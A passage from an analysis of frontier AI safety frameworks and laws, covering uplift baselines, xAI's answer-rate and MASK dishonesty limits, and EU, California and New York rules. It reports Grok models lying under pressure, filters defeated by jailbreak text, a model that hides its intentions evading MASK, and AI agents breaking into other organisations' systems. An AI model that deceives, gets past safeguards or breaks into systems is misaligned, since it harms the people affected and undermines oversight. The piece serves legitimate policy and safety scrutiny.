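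A model can provide meaningful uplift and still fall below the threshold, because better planning does not enable a non-expert to reliably make a weapon. But Amazon gives no scores for either group in the study, so readers cannot tell how near the model came to the threshold. Amazon also does not state whether participants used the model with its safeguards on, though it writes that the results for the other weapons confirmed "the effectiveness of our existing safety systems", which suggests that they did. If so, the study measured the uplift that remained after safeguards, whereas Amazon's threshold concerns what the model can do without them.

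### One model against two baselines

Suppose the chance of a successful biological attack in a given year is 1 in 10,000 without AI. Rival models that are already public have raised it to 4 in 10,000. A developer's new model would raise it to 5 in 10,000.

| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Chance after the release | Increase | Increase relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | Four times the original level |
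| Rival models already public | 4 in 10,000 | 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | A quarter of the current level |

Both rows are correct. A critic could cite the first to call the danger from AI severe, but that row overstates this developer's contribution, because rivals caused three-quarters of the increase. A developer could cite the second to call its contribution modest, but that row leaves out how dangerous the world had already become.

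Neither ratio shows how much harm the release would do. If an attack would kill a million people, the new model adds 100 expected deaths a year on either baseline.

### When each release joins the next baseline

Once the new model is public, it becomes one of the existing tools. The next developer's baseline is then 5 in 10,000, and if its model also raises the chance by a quarter, the chance becomes 6.25 in 10,000. The table continues the series.

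| Releases since the start | Yearly chance of an attack, per 10,000 | Multiple of the level with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 5 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 37.3 | 37.3 |

Every developer in the series can truthfully say that its model raised the existing risk by only a quarter, but the total more than doubles every four releases. After ten releases, the yearly chance is about 1 in 270. The Frontier Model Forum warns about this "risk creep."

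A relative standard also becomes more permissive as the existing risk grows. Suppose instead that each release adds the same 1 in 10,000. The first adds 25 per cent to the existing risk, the second adds 20 per cent, and the tenth adds less than 8 per cent. Each release adds 100 expected deaths a year, but the later ones look safer because the existing risk is higher.

Uplift studies would probably miss increases of this size. A trial with about 80 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a model that doubles a success rate from 20 to 40 per cent. For the same chance of detecting a rise of a quarter, from 20 to 25 per cent, it would need about 1,100 people per group. Ten developers could each run a respectable trial against the latest public models and detect no increase, even if the total risk had risen ninefold.

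The series assumes that every release makes attacks more likely. A new model that is neither more capable nor easier to misuse than those already public may add almost no risk. Better defences, such as faster vaccine production, could also lower the risk between releases. Developers using a moving baseline would then get credit for improvements they had not made.

### If equivalent models are freely available

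The case for using the current baseline is that withholding a model achieves little when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If an equally capable open-weights model is already on thousands of computers, withholding a new one denies researchers and businesses its benefits without making attackers less dangerous. A developer using a no-AI baseline might withhold it anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also take competitors' models into account in some form.

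This argument is strong when the alternative really is equivalent and nobody can withdraw it. It is weaker when the alternative is another company's closed model, which that company could restrict or improve. Suppose two such models exist, and either one alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 4 in 10,000. If one company withdraws its model, attackers switch to the other and the chance stays at 4 in 10,000. Under the marginal test, each company can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk, even though withdrawing both would lower the chance to 1 in 10,000.

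Two equally capable models may also be more dangerous than one. Suppose each model's safeguards stop 90 per cent of the attackers who try to get past them. If attackers who fail with one model try the other, and their chances are independent, 19 per cent succeed instead of 10 per cent. The real increase would probably be smaller, because the same attack often works on several models. Still, a developer cannot establish that its release adds no risk just by pointing out that a competitor's safeguards are no better than its own.

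### Contesting a finding of no significant uplift

Someone who doubts such a finding has to examine the comparison behind it. For any uplift study, a critic would need to know:

- which tools the control group had, including the names and versions of any AI models;
- whether the other group used the model with or without its safeguards, and how hard the developer had tried to bring out its full ability;
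- how many people took part, how skilled they were, and how much time and training they had;
- the results for both groups on each task, with the range of uncertainty;
- how large an increase the developer would have called significant, and whether it decided this before seeing the results.

Of the three companies, Meta promises to disclose the most about its testing. Its reports on new frontier models should describe its test methods, the time and resources it spent, and how comparable models performed, although it may redact trade secrets. Microsoft promises to share information about "relevant evaluations" and the model's risk rating. Amazon promises to share information about its safety evaluation, but for Nova 2.0 Lite it gave only a conclusion, without the scores.

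Independent researchers could run their own trial on a released model. With an open-weights model, they could remove the safeguards and measure its full ability. With a closed model, they can test only the public version, so a low result might reflect good refusals, while a high result would show that the safeguards had failed. They would need a safe task, a laboratory and probably hundreds of volunteers.

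Even a well-run trial that found a large effect might not prove a breach. The developer could say it had used a different baseline, or that its leaders had judged the effect too small to be "material" or "meaningful". None of the three companies has published a percentage at which uplift becomes significant.

The word "significant" is also confusing because in statistics it describes a result that chance alone would rarely produce. A small trial can miss a large effect, as the laboratory study shows, so a result that is not statistically significant does not show that the uplift is small. A developer could avoid this confusion by committing in advance to treat uplift as significant unless the trial rules out, for example, a 50 per cent increase in success. The laboratory study's interval runs up to 2.62, an increase of 162 per cent, so a model with that result would not pass, and its developer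 would have to add safeguards or run a larger trial.

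## xAI and the case for numerical limits

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used to define acceptable risk with two test scores. In its Risk Management Framework of 20 August 2025, xAI (2025) set these conditions for deploying a model:

- It answers fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" about biology and chemistry.
- Its dishonesty rate is below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test of whether models lie under pressure.

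Most developers had no such figures. METR names only xAI and Magic, a smaller company, as relying on quantitative benchmarks. xAI kept both limits when it revised and renamed the framework on 30 December (xAI, 2025), but removed them from the next version in June 2026. While the limits were in force, they made a breach of xAI's standard easy to show, though a model could meet both and still be dangerous.

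### What the two tests measure

xAI developed the restricted-query test with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The test mixes harmless questions with restricted ones, and the limit applies to the share of restricted questions that the model answers. In the framework, xAI lists the kinds of help it restricts, such as ways around controls on biological supplies.

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) describes the three steps of MASK. Testers first put the model in a situation that rewards lying. They then ask a neutral version of the question to find out what the model believes, and compare the two answers. In one example, the model plays a marketing assistant at the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. If the model says yes to the tourist but no to the neutral question, that counts as a lie. The dishonesty rate is the share of all questions on which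 the model contradicts a belief it holds consistently.

### A breach within a week

xAI published MASK scores for most of its main releases. The last two in the table come from altered tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a result on a modified set of questions, while SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. (SpaceXAI is xAI's new trading name.)

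| Model | Date of card | Dishonesty rate | Below 1 in 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1, with reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1, without reasoning | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
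| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, modified questions | Yes |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9%, changed grading | Yes, but xAI had dropped the limit |

Grok Code Fast 1 breached the limit six days after xAI set it. In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI argued that the score was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. It also judged the overall risk low because the model was less capable than Grok 4. But the framework has no exception for coding models or weaker ones, as AI Lab Watch pointed out in *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*. Readers can confirm the breach by comparing the framework with the model card.

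xAI's best defence is that the framework introduces its thresholds as ones the company "may utilize". This is weak, because the same document describes the MASK limit as the acceptance criterion for deployment.

Grok 4 Fast also exceeded the limit when it ran without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding an instruction to be truthful lowered the rate to 54 per cent without reasoning, still above the limit, and to 21 per cent with reasoning. xAI left this instruction out of the system prompt, the standing instructions it gives the deployed model, and recommended that developers add it themselves. Yet xAI wrote in its framework that it used the system prompt to tell its models not to deceive users, a second discrepancy that outsiders could find without testing anything.

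It is harder to tell whether xAI met the limit on restricted queries. The Grok 4 card gives answer rates of 0 to 1 per cent, but for a broader set of questions about serious crimes. The closest match is in xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), which reports that the filter screening users' questions missed 3 per cent of restricted biology questions and none of the restricted chemistry questions. When testers added text designed to defeat the filter, it missed 20 per cent of the biology questions and 12 per cent of the chemistry questions.

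The 20 per cent figure is four times the limit, but this doesn't establish a breach. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies under attack, and the model may have refused some of the questions that the filter missed.

### Who chooses the questions

Outsiders can run the original MASK test on any Grok model that xAI sells access to. Their results might differ slightly if they used another system prompt or another model to grade the answers, but those differences would probably not account for a score of 71.9 per cent. They cannot reproduce the Grok 4.20 score in the same way, because the card does not explain how xAI modified the questions.

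The restricted queries are internal, so outsiders cannot rerun that test. There are good reasons to keep them secret, since a public list would show attackers what to ask and let developers train their models to refuse those exact questions. But the choice of questions can determine whether a model passes. Suppose a model answers 12 of 200 restricted questions, or 6 per cent, and fails. If the developer adds 100 crude questions that the model always refuses, the rate drops to 4 per cent and the same model passes.

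Mistakes are also hard to spot from outside. In November 2025, xAI disclosed that its earlier cards had reported refusal results for English questions only, although it had said the test covered six languages. When it ran the test properly on Grok 4.1, the model answered 7 per cent of harmful questions with reasoning and 5 per cent without. The blog AI Lab Watch found that Grok 4 complied with a direct request for instructions to make sarin, a nerve agent, after xAI had reported answer rates near zero for the model. The blog suggested that xAI's test might include only questions where the user openly admits a harmful purpose.

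An outside organisation could hold the questions privately, run them on each release and publish the score. LatchBio already does something similar for biology with a safety benchmark, publishing its methods and each model's scores. SpaceXAI refers readers to this benchmark, but xAI has not promised to reach a particular score on it.

### Fifty attempts at a 4 per cent answer rate

As with Astra's refusal rate, even an accurate answer rate can make a model seem safer than it is, because users can try again. Suppose a model answers 4 per cent of restricted questions, within xAI's limit, and a user asks for the same dangerous information fifty times in different words. If each attempt has a 4 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87 per cent. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the answer rate would have to be about 0.1 per cent, one-fiftieth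 of xAI's limit.

This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, so that a refusal doesn't change the chance that the next attempt succeeds. Real attempts probably aren't. The model might always answer the same 4 per cent of questions and refuse the rest, in which case someone who needs an answer to one of the others could fail all fifty times. But a user who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it and succeed every time, as AI Lab Watch points out. The average rate doesn't show which case applies.

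One answer may not be enough to cause a catastrophe. If an attacker needs ten separate answers and can try fifty times for each, the chance of getting all ten is about 25 per cent under the same assumption (0.87¹⁰). If the developer bans the user after ten attempts, the chance of getting a given answer falls from about 87 per cent to about 34 per cent. A limit on the answer rate does not account for this protection, and AI Lab Watch found no apparent plan in xAI's framework for detecting misuse and responding to it.

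### What an honest score leaves out

xAI intended its MASK limit to show that the risk of losing control of a model was acceptable. AI Lab Watch calls this "crazy", and its reasons are persuasive. MASK measures whether a model will lie when its instructions push it towards a particular answer. As with OpenAI's tests for misaligned models, the greater danger is a model that hides its intentions, and such a model could get a perfect score on MASK.

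The limit was also very loose. Evasions do not count as lies, so a model with a dishonesty rate below half could still be honest less than half the time. Grok 2, an older model, lied on 63 per cent of the questions and was honest on 14 per cent. The rest were evasions and similar responses.

A model's score on one risk can improve while another risk gets worse. xAI thinks Grok 4.20 may have lied less than Grok 4 because it was better at following instructions. It says the same improvement made the model easier to misuse through a malicious system prompt. In xAI's tests with such prompts, Grok 4.20 cooperated with misuse 32 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for Grok 4.

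### How the limits disappeared

xAI (2026) removed both figures from the version that took effect on 30 June. Under the new text, the company releases a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". It reviews risk tiers for each kind of danger and adds a safety margin, but publishes neither the tiers nor the margin, although the European code of practice that it cites calls for measurable tiers. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment" of the evidence. xAI could have released Grok Code Fast 1 under this wording without an obvious breach.

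The Grok 4.6 card reports that the model scored below the framework's "safety thresholds" for dangerous knowledge, but readers can no longer check this because the June framework does not give the thresholds. The model scored 67.4 per cent on a test of practical virology, on which human experts had scored about 22 per cent. That may still be below xAI's threshold.

xAI also considers a refusal to help with useful biology "equally serious" to helping someone misuse it. This is a defensible view, since a model that refuses too much could slow down work on detecting outbreaks. But it might lead xAI to accept more dangerous answers than a company that worries mainly about misuse, and without a published limit outsiders can't tell how many.

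A later result also lacks a pass mark. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) reports that the model allowed 3.3 per cent of risky cybersecurity requests in the company's own test, and describes its safeguards as the company's best calibrated yet. Grok 4.8 was still in training on 10 November, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026).

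The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave xAI a failing grade for its safety work as a whole and lowered it from fourth place to seventh.

### How aviation and nuclear power set their limits

A developer could instead set a numerical limit on the chance of the harm itself, which the Frontier Model Forum calls a risk threshold.

Regulators derived aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours from accident records:

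1. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight-hours.
2. Failures of the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of them, so regulators aimed for no more than one such accident per ten million hours.
3. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided the target equally, which gave one in a billion for each.

European guidance describes the hundred as an arbitrary assumption, but engineers can still design to the resulting limit. If two backup systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, which meets the limit. This calculation also assumes that the failures are independent. If one fire could destroy both systems, the true risk would be much higher, so engineers have to look for shared causes of failure.

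In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 per cent to a nearby resident's existing risk of sudden accidental death. Nobody can measure that directly at a plant, so the regulator also uses a target that serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can estimate this from their records of component failures.

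In both industries, the tests are used to check whether a limit on harm is met. xAI set limits on test scores, but did not explain what chance of catastrophe would remain at a 5 per cent answer rate or a 50 per cent dishonesty rate.

### From a risk tolerance to a safeguard target

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), by Siméon Campos and colleagues at the French non-profit SaferAI, proposes a way to link a developer's risk tolerance, the greatest risk it will accept, to measurements of its models and safeguards. The developer would first state its tolerance, then work out how a harm could happen and set thresholds for two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator measures how dangerous the model is, for example by its score on a biology test. A key control indicator measures how well the safeguards work. When a model reaches a risk threshold, its safeguards must meet a matching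 control threshold, chosen to keep the overall risk within the tolerance.

Suppose a developer will accept a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that its model leads to a mass-casualty biological attack. Its experts estimate that 20 groups a year will seriously attempt one, and that full help from the unprotected model would raise each group's chance of success by 1 in 1,000. Without safeguards, the model would therefore add about 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack, 200 times what the developer accepts.

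The developer can now work out both thresholds:

- **Safeguards:** no more than 1 in 200 of these groups may get the model's full help.
- **Capability:** a model needs no safeguards if its full help would raise each group's chance of success by less than 1 in 200,000.

The safeguard target applies to a determined group, however many questions it asks, so it reflects the real danger much more closely than a rate per question does. A model with a 5 per cent answer rate would fall far short of the target, because a group that made fifty independent attempts would have a 92 per cent chance of getting any particular answer.

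Outsiders could also check more of the reasoning before any attack happened. A biosecurity expert could argue that 20 groups is too low, and a tester could show that safeguards stop far fewer groups than the developer claims.

### MIRI's criticism

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit organisation that warns of human extinction from AI, objected in 2025 that no developer's framework states how much residual risk the company accepts. xAI's limits applied to test scores, so they did not address this criticism.

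As of December 2026, the criticism still applies to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, Anthropic's risk ratings and Meta's pass marks all lack a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe.

### Can anyone estimate these probabilities?

The main objection to numerical risk limits is that nobody can reliably estimate the chance of an event that has never happened. Aviation regulators had accident records, whereas no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe. Unlike mechanical faults, attackers also adapt to safeguards. xAI made a related point in 2025, contrasting AI with aerospace engineering and arguing that a developer can't foresee everything the public will do with a model.

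Small changes to uncertain inputs can also change the calculated risk a lot. In the invented example, if the developer halves its estimates of the number of groups and of how much the model helps them, the calculated risk falls by three-quarters. The safeguards could then let through 1 group in 50 instead of 1 in 200. A company eager to release could choose the convenient figures and present the result as science. For reasons like these, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommended in 2024 that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds until risk estimates improve.

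The reply is that a vague standard requires the same estimate but leaves it unstated. Suppose a safety committee would refuse to release a model with a 1 in 100 yearly chance of causing a catastrophe. If it approves a model, it must believe the chance is lower than that, even if nobody writes down a number. Writing "acceptable" instead of a number does not reduce the uncertainty, and it makes the committee's belief harder for others to question.

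xAI's current framework supports this reply. The company writes that the probabilities of particular loss-of-control scenarios are difficult to predict. But it also writes that it estimates the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk before deciding whether to accept it. If it follows its own procedure, it already has estimates and could publish them with their limitations.

The reply does not make those estimates more accurate, and a single precise figure could give readers false confidence. Giving a range would be more honest. If experts thought that 20 to 200 groups a year might attempt an attack, a cautious developer would plan for 200 and let no more than 1 group in 2,000 get the model's full help. If the range were so wide that no test could show the safeguards were good enough at its upper end, the developer would have to admit that it did not know whether the risk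 was within its tolerance.

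## What the law adds to the wording

The European Union, California and New York now have laws that affect safety frameworks, but none sets a maximum acceptable chance of catastrophe. Each law leaves the developer to write its own standard for acceptable risk, then imposes duties such as publishing, justifying or following it. These duties make some breaches easier to prove, mainly those of process, but they help less when the standard depends on the developer's own judgement.

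### The EU Code: a written case for "acceptable"

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to such models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice from July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may also show that they comply by other means.

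Signatories promise to proceed with a model only if its systemic risks "are determined to be acceptable". The signatory makes that determination, so this is a judgement term. But the Code restricts how the signatory reaches its judgement:

1. It defines risk tiers based on capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier that the model has not reached.
2. It justifies how its use of the tiers ensures that each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable.
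3. It adds a safety margin for later gains in capability, tests that underestimated the model and safeguards that attackers get past.
4. If it does not find the risk acceptable, it restricts or withholds the model as necessary, adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, which only has to be "appropriate".

The signatory must also show its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The signatory normally sends the office a Model Report by the time the model goes on sale, and may redact only what national security law requires. The report contains a detailed justification for accepting the risk, an account of how the signatory decided to proceed, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The public gets at most a summary of the report. The office can ask for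 more samples and for records of key decisions.

The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This may be the Code's most useful requirement, because it makes a judgement partly testable. The developer of the invented biology model might write that its justification fails if a universal jailbreak stays public for more than ten days. If one stayed public for a month, the AI Office could check the dates and ask whether the developer had updated its report, as the Code requires, without having to estimate the chance of an attack. A developer could choose conditions that are unlikely ever to occur, but the AI Office could see that it had done so.

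### The Commission's powers and its first inquiries

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

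Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer only for acting intentionally or negligently, so a developer that took proper care but was wrong about the risk should not be fined. The same article covers incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information, so a developer that misdescribes its evidence in those answers to defend a weak judgement risks a fine.

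Members of the public cannot demand evidence themselves but can prompt the Commission to do so. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes separate channels for public complaints, businesses that build on these models, and whistleblowers.

According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, which the office reportedly considered insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) adds that the requests covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

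On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a defence because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a failure.

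The Code gives a serious incident involving a model, or a similar one, as an example of a reason to update that model's report. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face. If OpenAI had placed Sol on the EU market, the Commission could ask whether the company revised its justification after the break-in. The Commission could answer this narrower question without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

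### California: follow the framework you publish

*California SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Each developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists ten subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the review of those safeguards before deployment, but it does not specify how good the safeguards must be.

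The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes control.

California's law also partly sets the baseline for comparison. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", the legal term for a general-purpose AI model. A developer can point to a textbook, but not to a competitor's chatbot, to argue that its model's answers fall outside the definition. The developer's own framework may still let it consider competitors when it decides how much catastrophic risk to accept.

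A developer can violate the law in several ways, two of which bear directly on acceptance standards:

- It fails to comply with its own framework.
- It makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk or its compliance with the framework.

The second violation has an exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Good faith alone is not enough. The exception does not apply to the first violation, so a developer that promised a report before release and forgot to write one has failed to comply.

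Only the state's Attorney General can sue. The law gives that office no special right to inspect test results on request, so it would have to use its general investigative powers or obtain the results through a lawsuit. Developers regularly send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from their internal use of their models. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years.

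Employees may be the best source of evidence about a judgement term. One could, for example, have heard a safety committee admit that it did not believe its own conclusion. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer broke the law and report this to the Attorney General. But according to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments removed contractors from these protections, so an outside specialist hired to attack a model's safeguards might have less protection than an employee who reads the results.

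The same amendments added the good-faith exception and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The new maximum is less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered.

SB 53 also requires developers to publish a report no later than when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. In early November, Google DeepMind's index had no model card for Gemini 4 Carbon. If Carbon is such a model and Google did not publish the required information elsewhere in time, Google broke the law even though it did not break its own framework.

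### New York's lost "unreasonable risk" test

New York first passed a law that set an external standard for acceptable risk. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or a model's own criminal conduct.

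A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* points out that the law did not define "unreasonable", which left its meaning to later regulation or litigation. Still, the developer's opinion would not have settled the question. In the biology example, the Attorney General could have argued that it was unreasonable to release the model after two specialists had extracted partial help from it, even if the company's committee sincerely thought otherwise.

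The test never became part of the final law. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that replaced the text, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new version, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's law. It drops the ban on unreasonable risk, a duty to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and the Attorney General's right to see a nearly unredacted safety protocol on request.

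Although the change weakened other parts of the law, it broadened the ban on false or misleading statements. The first version banned only those a developer made "knowingly". The final version drops that requirement but includes California's exception for statements that were both honest and reasonable. A developer that carelessly misdescribed its safeguards would have had a better defence under the first version.

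New York's law also requires slightly more explanation than California's. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" the subject. A critic could argue that a bare promise of "acceptable" risk does not meet New York's requirement.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make rules under the Act and may consider additional requirements for reporting and publication. It could perhaps require companies to disclose the unpublished targets they set for their safeguards, such as OpenAI's efficacy thresholds. Disclosure would show whether a safeguard had met the developer's own target, but it would not set how much risk developers should accept.

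| | EU | California | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can demand evidence? | The Commission, through the AI Office | The Attorney General, through general powers or a lawsuit | The same, plus a new office that can require more reporting |
| What must they prove? | The developer failed in its duties under the AI Act; for signatories, the Code is the natural yardstick | It broke its own framework or made a materially false or misleading statement | The same |
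| What defences are there? | Compliance by other means; no intent or negligence; possibly the research exemption | For statements only, good faith together with reasonableness | The same |
| What is the maximum penalty? | 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A side effect of the two state laws is that developers are easier to sue if their standards are precise than if they are vague. xAI exceeded its own dishonesty limit with Grok Code Fast 1 in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If it had done the same in early 2026, while its framework still contained the limit, the Attorney General could have built a case from two public documents. xAI removed the limit in June 2026, though nothing shows that the law was the reason.

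Both states allow such changes. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Neither law specifies whether the old version binds the developer until the new one is published, so a developer that lowered its standard privately, released a model the next day and published the change three weeks later could argue that it had complied. The better reading is probably that the published version still applied, since otherwise the duty to comply with a public framework would mean little.

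### Two documents for one company

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 partly to meet these laws. It differs from the *Preparedness Framework* in several respects.

| Question | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| How large a harm counts? | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
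| When may OpenAI deploy a model? | When safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | When residual risk is "within acceptable levels", allowing for safety margins |
| What must it write down? | A Safeguards Report | A justification, including when it might no longer hold |
| May it lower its safeguards because of a competitor? | Yes, on three conditions | No such clause |
| Must it halt work on a Critical model? | Yes, until it has specified a Critical standard | No explicit duty |

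In the legal document, OpenAI covers smaller disasters and promises to record what would undermine its conclusion, but it does not make the acceptance standard clearer. If a model's risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will deploy it only after adding safeguards that "sufficiently minimize risk", so the new phrase still depends on the old one. OpenAI's one example of a safety margin is treating a model as dangerous when it cannot rule out that it is. This allows for uncertainty about the model's capabilities, but the Code also requires a margin for safeguards that fail.

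The division between the documents matters in California because OpenAI names the governance framework as the one SB 53 requires. OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model, which Astra put to the test, is only in the Preparedness Framework. The company could therefore argue that breaking this promise would not violate state law.

A critic can reply, with good reason, that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its function, as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risk, and the Preparedness Framework fits that description whatever OpenAI calls it. OpenAI also writes that the Preparedness Framework and the newer governance framework "together describe OpenAI's practices", and it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how it makes deployment decisions. No court has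 ruled on the question. The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex predates the governance framework, so this defence would not help OpenAI there.

For Astra, OpenAI's governance framework may also fall short of the EU Code, which requires at least one tier that the model has not reached. The framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the description of the third closely matches the Critical threshold that OpenAI decided Astra had reached. The May text has no fourth tier, so unless OpenAI has added one, perhaps in the fuller version that it gives the AI Office, the framework does not meet the requirement. The AI Office could check this without testing the model.

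Anthropic also has two documents. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks, for which the voluntary policy has no capability threshold. But the promise to keep classifiers "at least as robust" as the originals is in the voluntary policy. Anthropic could argue, as OpenAI could, that California's duty to comply covers only the document written for SB 53, and a critic could give the same answer.

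The ban on misleading statements is harder to avoid in this way because it covers what a developer writes in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk, including a voluntary policy, a system card or a blog post.

### Can a claim to have met your own standard be false?

Suppose a developer announces that its safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, and its framework leaves that judgment to its chief executive. If the chief executive did judge the risk acceptable, the announcement may seem impossible to prove false.

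US securities law offers an analogy, though it protects investors and would not bind a court applying SB 53. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes had told investors it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought its shares sued. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But it described three ways in which an opinion can still create liability:

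- The speaker does not actually hold it.
- It contains a false statement of fact.
- It leaves out facts about how the speaker formed it, and the omission misleads a reasonable reader.

In the invented biology example, the announcement would be false if the chief executive had written privately that the safeguards were inadequate but the company had to release anyway. It would also be false if it included the claim that no specialist had extracted useful help, because two had. It could mislead if the company had never run the tests that readers would expect such a claim to be based on, or if all its safety advisers had objected.

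The third route probably matters most for AI developers, because it does not require proof that anyone lied. But the Court said that an opinion is not misleading merely because the speaker left out a fact pointing the other way, since readers know that people weigh conflicting evidence. Failing to mention that one adviser out of ten disagreed would probably not make an opinion misleading.

The Court distinguished "we believe we are obeying the law", an opinion, from "we are obeying the law", a statement of fact. A critic could argue that a developer that writes "our safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk", without "we believe", has stated a fact. The developer could reply that any reader would take the sentence as an opinion, because "sufficiently" is plainly a matter of judgement. The developer's argument seems stronger, unless it has published a measure of what is sufficient.

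Anthropic's August risk report shows how difficult a real case could be. The public version left out the company's private doubts about whether AI had already doubled the pace of its research, and a critic could call that omission misleading. Anthropic could answer that its published statement was honest and reasonable because it matched the company's best estimate. It could also argue that a statement about the pace of research is not a statement about catastrophic risk. That argument is less convincing because Anthropic's own policy treats a doubling as a warning of such risk. Anthropic would probably win, but the dispute would be about documents rather than the probability of a disaster.

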